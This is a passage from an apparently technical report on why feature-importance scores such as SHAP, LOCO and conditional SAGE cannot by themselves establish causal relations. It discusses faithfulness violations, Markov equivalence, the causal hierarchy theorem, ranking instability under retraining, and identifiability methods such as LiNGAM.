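They also apply the rules to a published claim that the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. If the claim is true, amygdala activity and memory performance should be dependent, but independent given hippocampal activity. Even if both predictions hold, the hippocampus could be driving the amygdala instead. We could conclude only that amygdala activity is not a direct cause of memory performance.

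In their own experiment, 18 men either rested or planned a reaching movement while electrodes recorded their brain waves. Comparing the two models suggested that rhythms of 8 to 14 Hz over sensorimotor or visual areas respond directly to the instruction to plan, and that activity in some higher areas responds only through other brain processes. The rules in the table support the claim about indirect effects but are not enough to support the claim about direct effects, because a feature that is relevant in both models can still be an indirect effect. This happens, for example, when the feature and the target both affect a third feature.

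### Shapley values and causal position

A Shapley value averages over subsets of features, so it combines a feature's dependence with Y on its own and its dependence given other features into one number. Ma and Tourani worked out the consequences of this in a faithful causal graph. Their value function v(S) measures how well the best model predicts Y from the features in S, as in conditional SAGE.

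They proved that a feature is a direct cause or direct effect of Y exactly when *every* one of its contributions is positive. A single contribution of zero therefore rules out an arrow between the feature and Y in either direction. For salt, the contribution is 1 when salt comes first and 0 when blood pressure is already present. The average is 0.5, and no one can tell from that number alone that one contribution was zero.

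The size of the average is just as unreliable. In one of Ma and Tourani's examples, the target T and another variable S each equal A + B + C plus a separate noise term, where A, B and C are independent causes of both. The three causes and the two noise terms all have the same variance. S neither causes T nor results from it, but its Shapley value is 0.255, while each real cause has a value of only 0.165, because S combines all three causes in one number.

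In another example, a variable C affects T only through two direct causes, A and B, which interact much like the coins in exclusive-or. C gets an attribution of 0.219, more than A and B combined (0.090 each). Selecting only the top-ranked feature would keep C and drop A and B, which together make C redundant. Ma and Tourani present these examples to show that such cases are possible, and leave open how common they are in real data.

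They also state a positive theorem that is too strong. They claim that if conditioning on V makes U independent of the target, but conditioning on U doesn't make V independent of the target, then V has the larger Shapley value. The proof assumes that U stays independent of the target when the analyst also conditions on further features, but conditioning on a collider can make them dependent again.

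The electrode example gives a counterexample, which was calculated for this report and is not a published result. Suppose we add a feature V that is a very noisy copy of Y, with a correlation of 0.1. X2 is independent of Y given V, but V still depends on Y given X2. If v is the reduction in squared error, X2's Shapley value is 0.216 and V's is 0.005. The theorem holds if U remains independent of the target given V and *any* set of other features, as in a simple chain.

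### Effects that cancel

All these results assume faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel. Take the earlier example in which exercise burns calories but also stimulates appetite. Let exercise X have variance 1, and let

appetite A = X + noise,
weight Y = A − X + noise,

where both noise terms have variance 1. Substituting A into the second equation removes X entirely, so exercise and weight are independent even though exercise is a direct cause of weight.

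The same data can arise from a graph with no arrow from exercise to weight. In this graph, exercise (X) and weight (Y) are independent causes of appetite (A), with A = X + 0.5 Y + noise, where Y has variance 2 and the noise has variance 0.5. All variances and correlations match those of the earlier graph, so if the variables are Gaussian, the whole distribution does too. Exercise is now a suppressor, like the electrode near the eye.

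Observational data can't distinguish the two graphs, but an experiment could. If people exercised more while a drug kept their appetite constant, they would lose weight under the first pair of equations but not under the alternative. If we assume faithfulness, we choose the suppressor graph, because its arrows imply the independence without a cancellation.

The table gives the scores under squared error for the three cases.

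| Feature | Position relative to Y | LOCI | LOCO | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | indirect cause | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Blood pressure | direct cause | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Main electrode | direct effect | 0.476 | 0.909 | 0.693 |
| Electrode near the eye | other cause of an effect | 0 | 0.433 | 0.216 |
| Exercise | direct cause, effects cancel | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Appetite | direct cause | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

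Exercise and the electrode near the eye have the same pattern of zero and non-zero scores, although only exercise is a cause.

### Why near-cancellations matter

*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) showed why the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have probability zero, is insufficient for finite samples.

In their example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes, which nobody recorded. All three are standardised, and

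X = 0.9 Z + noise,
Y = 0.72 X − 0.8 Z + noise.

The correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, yet making people smoke one standard deviation more would increase disease by 0.72 standard deviations. The correlation shows none of this effect, whereas in the exercise example the total effect was zero.

If the coefficient is −0.79 instead of −0.8, the distribution is faithful again, but the correlation is only 0.009. A test at the 5 percent level would need about 47,000 observations to have an even chance of detecting it. With fewer, a standard procedure would usually accept independence and conclude that smoking doesn't cause the disease. For any larger sample, a coefficient close enough to −0.8 would lead to the same result.

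Robins and colleagues proved a formal version of this. If the time order is unknown or there may be hidden common causes, some procedures are *pointwise* consistent under faithfulness, but no informative procedure is *uniformly* consistent. Pointwise consistency means that, for each faithful distribution, the probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows, though the procedure may answer "no conclusion". Uniform consistency would require one sample size that keeps the error probability low for all distributions with an effect of at least a given size. Without it, an analyst never knows whether the sample is large enough.

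This obstacle is separate from the difficulty of testing conditional independence. The theorem holds even for Gaussian variables, for which uniformly consistent tests of correlations exist. It makes no assumption about the form of the procedure, so it covers Bayesian and score-based methods. Like the theorem on testing, it should also cover rules that convert importance scores into causal claims, though this extension is this report's own argument and not a published result.

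### How common near-violations are

If near-cancellations were rare, the theorem would matter little in practice. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (2013), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues measured how often they occur. They generated random causal graphs with linear equations and drew each arrow's coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. They looked for partial correlations (correlations given a set of other variables) that were below a threshold λ in absolute value even though the graph didn't force them to be zero.

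The table shows the share of graphs in which they found at least one such correlation, for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable. The last column gives the number of observations needed for a 50% chance of detecting a correlation exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold λ | Share of graphs with a near-violation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 400 |
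| 0.01 | about 90 percent | about 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70 percent | about 4 million |

The shares are high partly because a near-violation has many chances to occur. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 correlations.

Some near-violations occur because an arrow is weak or an effect fades along a chain. To separate these from cancellations, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every arrow's coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This removed a large share of the near-violations in trees, where only one path connects any two variables. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths, because strong effects can cancel too.

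The exact shares depend on the coefficients being drawn uniformly. Uhler and colleagues point out that more coefficients near zero would produce more near-violations, and more coefficients near −1 and 1 would produce fewer. The shares also include any graph in which even one correlation is too small, although a claim about a single feature may depend on only a few correlations. The PC algorithm, a standard method that infers a graph from conditional-independence tests, needs only some of the correlations, but the share of graphs with near-violations fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only those.

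The problem disappears if the analyst knows the causal order and has recorded all common causes. Each possible arrow then corresponds to one regression coefficient. If exercise comes before appetite and appetite before weight, regressing weight on exercise and appetite recovers exercise's direct effect of −1, even though exercise and weight are uncorrelated.

### Stronger forms of faithfulness

Researchers who want to infer graphs without a known order have responded by strengthening the assumption. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, assume that every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero is larger than some fixed λ. With Gaussian variables and no hidden common causes, a uniformly consistent test can then determine whether the true graph belongs to a given Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply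 the same conditional independences. The usual algorithms achieve this without changes.

The assumption is restrictive because it excludes weak arrows as well as near-cancellations. With λ = 0.01, it is false for about 90 percent of the sparse ten-variable graphs that Uhler and colleagues simulated.

A milder version by Zhang and Spirtes requires each partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the coefficient of the arrow between them, so a small partial correlation indicates a small direct effect. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they delete insignificant variables and interpret the remaining coefficients causally. An analyst who drops features with low importance scores would be making the same assumption.

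This version allows weak arrows, but a uniformly consistent procedure must then return "no conclusion" more often. Zhang and Spirtes prove that this is unavoidable even when only two graphs are possible. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) later developed another condition, which Uhler and colleagues describe as less restrictive than strong faithfulness, though it also leaves some cases undecided.

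The data cannot confirm any of these assumptions either. In the exercise example, the correlations fit the suppressor graph perfectly, and every correlation that should be non-zero is at least 0.5 in absolute value. An analyst who checked for strong faithfulness would find no violation and would still infer the wrong graph.

### Ultra-marginal feature importance

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) proposes building the causal requirement into the importance score itself. Under its "blood relation" axiom, a feature should get a positive score if and only if it causes Y, is an effect of Y, or shares a cause with Y, directly or through other variables.

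Janssen and colleagues score X by first removing from the other features everything that depends on X, then measuring how much prediction improves when X is added to these cleaned features. For Gaussian data, cleaning a feature means subtracting its linear regression on X. They prove that the score satisfies the axiom if the distribution is faithful and the measure of predictive power tracks the information about Y.

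The three cases show how much depends on faithfulness.

- **Salt.** Cleaned blood pressure is M − X. Adding salt lowers the squared error from 2 to 1, so salt gets a positive score, as the axiom requires. LOCO gave it zero.
- **Electrode near the eye.** The cleaned main electrode is X1 − X2, which already contains everything useful. X2 gets zero, which is also correct because it shares only an effect with Y.
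- **Exercise.** Cleaned appetite is A − X, and adding exercise doesn't improve the prediction. Exercise gets zero although it is a direct cause of weight, so the axiom fails.

No score computed from observational data can satisfy the axiom for exercise under both graphs. The graphs produce the same data, but the axiom requires a positive score under the graph with cancelling effects and a zero score under the suppressor graph.

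Janssen and colleagues defend the faithfulness assumption with simulations in which sparse Gaussian graphs were generally faithful. Uhler and colleagues' results weaken that defence, because a faithful distribution can be too close to an unfaithful one to tell apart with any realistic sample size.

For Gaussian data, the method also adds little to a simple correlation. The score is provably zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Under squared error, the score equals LOCI because the cleaned features are uncorrelated with X, so the variance they explain adds to the variance X explains. The method is more useful when features interact. In the exclusive-or example, it gives each coin 0.25, while LOCI gives each zero.

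Janssen and colleagues also simulated non-Gaussian data in which two features were linked to Y only through a collider. Their method gave both features scores near zero, while MCI, the largest-contribution score, gave them more than half of the total importance.

On data from breast cancer patients, they compared 10 genes known to be associated with the disease with 40 genes whose values they had shuffled among the patients. The linear regression version of their method classified 98 percent of the genes correctly. MCI gave every gene a non-zero score, so it classified only 20 percent correctly. But shuffling removes a gene's links to everything else, so this experiment tests whether a score ignores pure noise, not whether it handles suppressors.

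Even where the axiom holds, a positive score doesn't show that a feature causes Y, because effects of Y and features that only share a cause with Y also get positive scores. Janssen and colleagues chose this broad definition of importance deliberately, arguing that it can't be restricted to causes because X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y imply the same conditional independences.

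## Separate causes from effects

In 1990, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl worked out which causal graphs, such as a chain and a fork, imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs do so exactly when

- they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point, and
- they have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders A → B ← C with no arrow between A and C.

Two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whichever other variables one conditions on, so the independences show which pairs have arrows. If A and C have no arrow between them but both have one to B, the independences also show whether B is a collider. In a chain or a fork, A and C are independent only when one conditions on B, while in a collider they are independent only when one leaves B out. If A and C do have an arrow between them, they are dependent either way, so the independences can't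 show whether B is a collider.

Graphs that agree on both points form a Markov equivalence class. Classes vary widely in size. The collider A → B ← C is the only graph in its class. If every pair among ten variables is joined by an arrow, there are no independences, and the class contains 3,628,800 graphs, one for each ordering of the variables.

### Three graphs for the worked dataset

In the worked dataset, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.48, which is the product of their correlations with Y (0.6 × 0.8). Two Gaussian features have this correlation when they are independent given Y. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, then there is an arrow between Y and each feature but none between the features. Y can't be a collider, because X1 and X2 would then be uncorrelated, so three graphs remain.

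| Graph | Equations | Effect on Y of raising X1 by 1 | Effect on Y of raising X2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X2 | Y = 0.6 X1 + noise, X2 = 0.8 Y + noise | 0.6 | 0 |
| X2 → Y → X1 | Y = 0.8 X2 + noise, X1 = 0.6 Y + noise | 0 | 0.8 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | X1 = 0.6 Y + noise, X2 = 0.8 Y + noise | 0 | 0 |

If the noise gives every variable a variance of 1, all three graphs generate the same distribution. The importance scores depend only on that distribution, so they are also the same. For example, marginal SHAP gives X1 a score of 0.281 and X2 a score of 0.665 at the point (1, 1), whichever graph is true.

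Under the first graph, X2 has the higher score but no effect on Y. For example, Y could be the severity of an infection, X1 the dose of virus the patient inhaled, and X2 the patient's fever. Fever is the better predictor of severity, but lowering it doesn't cure the infection. Under the third graph, neither feature is a cause. The top-ranked feature causes Y only under the second graph, and even there X1 has a positive score but no effect.

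If we drop the faithfulness assumption, more graphs fit the data. For instance, X1 and X2 could share a hidden common cause and both affect Y, with direct effects of 0.281 and 0.665. The marginal SHAP scores at (1, 1) would then equal the causal effects. But this graph also requires a coincidence, because conditioning on Y creates a dependence between X1 and X2 that would have to cancel their existing correlation exactly. So faithfulness, which researchers need to infer graphs from data, excludes the graph in which the naive reading of the scores is correct.

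### Why no attribution can choose between the graphs

The same problem affects every attribution computed from observational data. The argument for this is short, though it isn't a published theorem about attributions.

Suppose an analyst collects observations, trains a model, computes an attribution and applies a rule such as "if X2 has the highest score, report that X2 causes Y". The result depends only on the data and any random numbers the computer draws. Two causal models that generate the same data distribution therefore generate the same distribution of attributions, and the analyst reports "X2 causes Y" with the same probability p under both.

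If X2 causes Y in one model and not in the other, the rule is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of reporting a cause that is real, so it is at most p. Specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting one that isn't, so it is at most 1 − p. Therefore

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which a coin flip also achieves. In the worked dataset, the rule "the top-ranked feature is a cause" reports X2 almost every time. For the claim that X2 causes Y, its sensitivity over the three graphs is therefore about 1 and its specificity about 0. A rule that has to name one of the three graphs does no better. Its probabilities of being right under each graph add up to at most 1, so under at least one graph it is right no more than a third of the time.

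Bilodeau and colleagues derived the same bound for questions about the model, but one can avoid theirs by running the model on more inputs. When the question is which variables are causes and which are effects, neither a better model nor more observational data helps. The bound also applies to methods that analyse the data directly, without attributions.

The argument requires two causal models that generate the same data but differ on whether the feature causes Y. If the analyst assumes nothing, such a pair exists for every feature X that is associated with Y. Whatever order the variables are put in, their joint distribution is the product of the first variable's distribution and the distribution of each later variable given those before it. Each order therefore gives a causal model of the data. X causes Y in a model that puts X first and Y second, while no feature causes Y in a model that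 puts Y first.

Knowing that X comes before Y isn't enough to determine X's effect on Y if there may be hidden common causes. Suppose that 40 percent of patients took a drug and recovered, 10 percent took it and didn't recover, 15 percent recovered without it, and 35 percent neither took it nor recovered. The recovery rate is 80 percent with the drug and 30 percent without it, so any sensible attribution would give the drug a high score. If everyone had taken the drug, the 40 percent would still have recovered and the 10 percent still wouldn't have, but we can't tell from the data what would have happened to the other half. So between 40 and 90 percent would have recovered if everyone had taken the drug, and between 15 and 65 percent if nobody had. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from −25 to +75 percentage points. A range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes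 zero.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much observational data can leave open. In one construction, a fair coin flip sets the first variable, and three middle variables copy it. Each of the last three variables is directly caused by the first variable and by some, all or none of the middle three, and it is 1 exactly when all its direct causes are 1. The nine possible arrows from the middle three to the last three give 512 possible graphs, but all seven variables are always equal in the observational data, whichever graph is true. If all graphs are equally likely, no method that uses only observations can predict the results of interventions correctly with probability above 1/512, whatever the sample size.

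This example is extreme because exact copies violate faithfulness. For n variables, Emadi shows that faithfulness reduces the missing information in the worst case from the order of n² bits to the order of n log n. Knowing the graph reduces it to a constant if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has a positive probability.

The published result closest to the sensitivity bound is a theorem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026). A learner's error is the share of permitted interventions for which it predicts the wrong result. If two models fit the data equally well but predict different results for 40 percent of these interventions, the learner's expected error is at least 20 percent for one of them. In the paper's setting, the learner already knows each variable's direct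 causes, and the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs that never occur in the data.

Researchers demonstrated the problem with images of three digits in which ink colour always corresponded to digit size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' predictions differed from shape-based labels 26 percent of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

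### What the scores leave out

Observational data sometimes contain more causal information than the scores do. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, and both cause Y:

Y = 0.281 X1 + 0.665 X2 + noise.

The best predictor is the same function as in the worked dataset, so marginal SHAP gives the same scores for every input. The average absolute scores, 0.224 and 0.531, are also the same in both datasets, so bar charts of these averages look identical.

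But X1 and X2 are now uncorrelated in the data, and they become dependent given Y. This pattern matches the unshielded collider X1 → Y ← X2, the only graph in its equivalence class. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, an analyst with the data can conclude that both features cause Y. Under the same assumptions, at most one of them causes Y in the worked dataset.

The information would still be there if the analyst had kept the score for every row. In the worked dataset, the two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.48, as the features do, and averaging each column removes that correlation. Other scores can differ between the two datasets. At (1, 1), for instance, conditional SHAP gives 0.373 and 0.573 in the worked dataset and 0.281 and 0.665 in the new one. But to find out whether Y is a collider, it is simpler to test X1 against X2, once without Y and once given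 Y. Neither test has Y as its target, so a list of importance scores for predicting Y doesn't normally include their results.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's ladder has three rungs: associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the answers to questions on one rung almost never determine all the answers on the next. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) restates the theorem in a form that also shows which assumptions data could confirm.

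Ibeling and Icard strengthen "almost never" to "never" for the step from associations to interventions. They prove that without assumptions, an observational distribution never determines the results of all possible interventions, even if the outcome never varies. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees makes the temperature independent of the heating, but switching the heating off would still cool the room.

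The results of interventions do not always determine counterfactuals. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients given the drug recover, as do half of those not given it. Perhaps half of all patients always recover and the other half never do, so the drug makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps there are four equal groups: patients who always recover, who never recover, who recover only with the drug, and who recover only without it. Both possibilities give the same trial results, but the drug cures no patients in the first and 25 percent in the second. This example is adapted from Ibeling and Icard.

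In general, if a is the recovery rate with the drug and b is the rate without it, the share of patients who recover only with the drug is at least the larger of 0 and a − b, and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. The width of this range is the smallest of a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b, so the trial determines the share exactly only if one of the two rates is 0 or 100 percent.

If we plot a and b as a point in a square, the exceptions lie on its four edges. The edges have no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on one. In the same sense, experiments "almost never" determine every counterfactual, because the causal models for which they do have measure zero.

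Statements about measure depend on how we suppose the model is chosen at random. Ibeling and Icard's version avoids this by using a topological notion of smallness, under which the set of exceptions is "meager". The edges of the square are also meager, because every disc inside the square contains a smaller disc that doesn't touch an edge.

In practice, meagerness here means that an assumption can't be statistically verified. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if some sequence of tests accepts it with a probability approaching 1 when it is true, and with at most a fixed probability at every sample size when it is false. Nobody can verify in this sense that the recovery rate without the drug is exactly zero, because no finite trial can distinguish zero from one in a billion. Ibeling and Icard prove that nobody can verify any assumption that would let experiments answer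 all counterfactual questions either, even if they can run every conceivable experiment and know the order in which the variables occur.

This obstacle is separate from the difficulty of testing conditional independence. The models in the proof have only yes-or-no variables, for which conditional dependence is verifiable.

The theorem concerns exact answers, and approximate ones are often available. If the recovery rate without the drug is at most 1 percent, the trial determines the share of patients cured by the drug to within one percentage point. A trial can verify that the rate is below 1 percent when that is true. Cases close to the measure-zero exceptions are useful here, whereas near-violations of faithfulness caused trouble.

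Neither version of the theorem rules out causal inference under assumptions, because both concern the set of *all* causal models, and an assumption restricts that set. If we know that X1 → Y → X2 is the right graph for the worked dataset and that there are no hidden common causes, the slope of Y on X1, 0.6, is the causal effect of X1 on Y. The models satisfying this assumption have measure zero among all models, but that doesn't count against it, since nobody draws models at random. As Ibeling and Icard point out, researchers often justify such assumptions with expert knowledge.

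However, observational data can't confirm an assumption that separates models with the same data distribution, though they can sometimes refute one. The graph X1 → Y → X2 implies that X1 and X2 are independent given Y, so finding that they are dependent given Y would count against it. But finding independence would support the other two graphs just as much.

### Unstable rankings and causal ambiguity

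A preprint from May 2026 claims that one proof explains both why importance rankings change when a model is retrained and why observational data can't orient some causal arrows. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, begin with three requirements for a ranking of features:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
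- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to each model if two acceptable models disagree about the order of two features. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so it contradicts one of them.

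This is correct, but it nearly restates the premise that the models disagree. Correlation matters only for showing that such models exist. If two features play interchangeable roles in the process that generates the data, swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped.

Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, can favour one of two similar features during training. If the first tree splits on one feature, later trees fit the remaining errors, and the other feature has less left to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive that for features with correlation ρ, the favoured feature's score should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's. They base this formula on split counts. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratio of split counts in their simulations was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth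 3. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

The retraining results are more useful than the theorem. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 gradient-boosting models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. Two measures of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Two other features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2 percent.

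Part of the instability came from testing each model on a different test set. With different test sets, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable, meaning they swapped places more than 10 percent of the time. When all models shared the same training and test data, 102 pairs were unstable. When the researchers also switched off all random sampling during training, the 50 models gave identical rankings.

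Such instability can affect individuals. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated types of income, 43 percent of rejected applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

The preprint also reports a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 52 of the datasets (68 percent), at least one pair of correlated features was unstable. Caraker and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but a sample that small can also make a stable pair look unstable. By their figures, if only 5 percent of models rank a pair in the less common order, the pair has a 7.5 percent chance of looking unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would look unstable about 90 percent of the time.

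As a remedy, they recommend averaging the scores of many retrained models. In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. For the two measures of cell nucleus size, the rate was still 30 percent with 25 models. They report that it fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models. If they drew these without repetition, every average used the same models, and the rate had to be zero.

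### Does the same proof cover causal graphs?

Caraker and colleagues apply the same three requirements to rules that choose arrow directions in causal discovery. They claim that if an equivalence class contains at least two graphs, no rule can be faithful to each dataset, stable across datasets, and complete, meaning that it directs every arrow. One can either choose a single graph that is unfaithful to some datasets or leave the ambiguous arrows undirected. They derive this impossibility result from a general theorem about decisions with symmetric options, where each option is best for an equal share of datasets.

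The first problem is that the proof counts two graphs in the equivalence class for three variables connected as X – Y – Z, but there are three: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. This undermines the proof because the three graphs aren't symmetric. Exchanging X and Z turns one chain into the other but leaves the fork unchanged. No symmetry turns a chain into the fork, so each graph need not be best for a third of the datasets.

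The second problem is more serious. The proof assumes that random variation makes some datasets favour one direction and some the other. But equivalent graphs fit *every* dataset equally well. For the three graphs of the worked dataset, let r1 and r2 be the correlations of X1 and X2 with Y in a sample of n observations. The logarithm of the best achievable likelihood is

−(n/2) × [ln(1 − r1²) + ln(1 − r2²)] + constant,

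with the same constant for all three graphs. No sample favours any of them.

A trivial rule therefore avoids the claimed impossibility. Suppose an analyst answers X1 → Y → X2 whenever the data indicate this equivalence class. The answer is complete and doesn't change from sample to sample, and no other graph in the class fits any sample better. But the answer may be false, and no dataset will reveal this. Retrained models, by contrast, do disagree with one another, so a ranking can contradict some of them.

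Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Such a check establishes that the conclusions follow from the premises, but it can't show that datasets actually favour different arrow directions.

The experiments also contain inconsistencies. To find out when rankings become stable, Caraker and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied the difference between their effects on the outcome. They report the results twice, the second time as a finer version of the first.

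| Difference between the effects | Swaps, first report | Swaps, second report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 percent | 48 percent |
| 0.2 | 48 percent | 0 |
| 0.3 | 40 percent | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 percent | 0 |
| 0.7 | 19 percent | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is stable only when the effects differ by more than 0.7 in the first set of results, but a difference of 0.2 is enough in the second. The results for a correlation of 0.95 and a difference of 1.0 also conflict: one is 27 percent and the other is zero. These simulations therefore can't show how much the effects of two correlated features must differ for their ranking to be reliable.

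Caraker and colleagues also conclude from the second set that switching to conditional SHAP has no advantage. But they used the software's "interventional" option, which is another name for marginal SHAP, and they concede that it doesn't exactly implement the conditional version. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what complete and linear methods can reveal. Caraker and colleagues misreport this as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although marginal SHAP has both properties.

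These objections do not undermine the ranking theorem or the evidence that retraining can reorder correlated features of similar importance. The advice to leave ambiguous arrows undirected is also sound, but it follows directly from the fact that equivalent graphs can generate the same data.

Unstable rankings and causal ambiguity can each occur without the other. Two interchangeable causes of Y can swap ranks every time someone retrains the model, even if an experiment has shown that both are causes. In the worked dataset, which has 1,000 observations, the gap between the two regression coefficients is more than 11 times its standard error, so retraining on new samples would practically never change the order. Averaging many models would make it more certain that X2 ranks first, but it would do so equally under all three graphs and so couldn't help identify the correct one.

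## Add the assumptions or experiments that the attribution lacks

Three causal graphs fit the worked dataset equally well, so choosing among them takes information that the data don't contain. Finding out which variable came first takes little effort and may rule out one or two graphs. A randomised experiment is much more informative, because it can show whether X2 causes Y even if nobody knows the graph.

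### Time order and expert knowledge

An effect can't come before its cause. In the infection example, the patient inhales the virus (X1) before falling ill (Y), and the fever (X2) follows, so only X1 → Y → X2 remains.

A wrong time order sometimes conflicts with the data. If an expert says that both features come before Y, that order fits the data only through an exact cancellation, so either the order is wrong or faithfulness fails. But if an expert wrongly puts the fever (X2) first and the dose (X1) last, there is no conflict, because X2 → Y → X1 fits the data perfectly.

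If both features do come before Y and no common cause is missing, the regression coefficients 0.281 and 0.665 are the direct effects on Y. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, generalise this. They take the change in a model's prediction when one feature goes from 0 to 1 while the others keep their values, and average it over a dataset. Their theorem says that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of Y, under four conditions:

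- faithfulness holds;
- the data include every relevant variable;
- no feature is a direct or indirect effect of Y;
- the model reproduces the probability of Y given the features exactly.

The analyst doesn't need to know the order among the features. A biologist, for example, may know that gene activity affects the amount of a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

The theorem is not quite right, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. In an unpublished counterexample, half of all patients carry a mutation. A drug raises the recovery rate of non-carriers from 20 to 60 percent and lowers that of carriers from 80 to 40 percent. Doctors give the drug to 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers. The drug is a direct cause of recovery, but its average effect is zero. Faithfulness holds because every pair of variables is dependent, with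 or without conditioning on the third. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this cancellation.

Hidden variables create false positives. In the earlier example with unrecorded smoking, earaches help predict cancer when the model also uses gum as an input, so their average effect on the prediction is non-zero. Cheng and colleagues prove that testing whether the feature is independent of Y without conditioning on other variables, as earaches are, can detect such cases. The test misses other false positives, for instance when the recorded variables between a feature and Y are all colliders that also cause Y.

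They also say that a causal reading is impossible if Y has an unrecorded direct cause with no link to any feature, which seems too strong. Such a cause acts like the noise term in Y's equation and makes effects harder to detect, but it doesn't create false ones.

In simulations with 40 to 80 variables and 10,000 observations, the agreement between direct causes and features with non-zero average effects was 92 to 100 percent without hidden variables and 84 to 99 percent with them. As printed, the formula for agreement can't give values below 100 percent. The intended measure is probably the share of true causes that the method finds. This measure ignores false positives, so the simulations provide little evidence of how often false positives occur.

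A further experiment shows how hard the fourth condition is to meet. On simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted repair costs with 98.6 percent accuracy. The six features with the largest average effects in the logistic regression all described direct causes, but in the random forest, the features ranked fourth, fifth and sixth did not.

### Mechanisms that leave a trace of direction

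The three graphs are indistinguishable partly because the variables are Gaussian. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) assumes linear equations, independent non-Gaussian noise terms, and no unmeasured common causes. Under these assumptions, observational data determine the whole graph.

Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Only the true direction, from X to Y, has prediction errors that are independent of the predictor. The best prediction of Y from X is X, and its error is N, which is independent of X. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and its error, (X − N)/2, is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. The error must be zero when Y = 2, because X and N must both equal 1, but it can be anything from −1 to 1 when Y = 0. If X and N were Gaussian with equal variances, X − N and X + N would be independent, so the errors would be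 independent of the predictor in both directions.

DirectLiNGAM, a later version of the method, applies this to many variables. It regresses each of the other variables on a candidate and checks whether the candidate is independent of the errors left over. It puts a variable that passes first in the causal order, removes its influence from the rest and repeats. The method doesn't assume faithfulness, so in the exercise example, where two effects on weight cancel, it would find the true graph if the noise were non-Gaussian.

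Additive noise models replace the linear equations with nonlinear ones of the form Y = g(X) + N, where N is independent of X. The causal direction is then usually identifiable even if the noise is Gaussian. For example, let X be symmetric around zero and Y = X² + N with a little noise. The best prediction of X from Y is always zero, but its errors are larger when Y is larger. Because the errors depend on Y, an additive noise model from Y to X doesn't fit.

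If the assumption is wrong, the errors may depend on the predictor whichever direction is fitted. This typically happens when there is a hidden common cause or the noise is not additive. But a good fit in one direction does not by itself prove that the causation runs that way, because any joint distribution also has a causal model in the opposite direction, with an equation of some other form, and only the assumption excludes it. If the noise is nearly Gaussian, the difference between the two directions also becomes too small to detect in a realistic sample.

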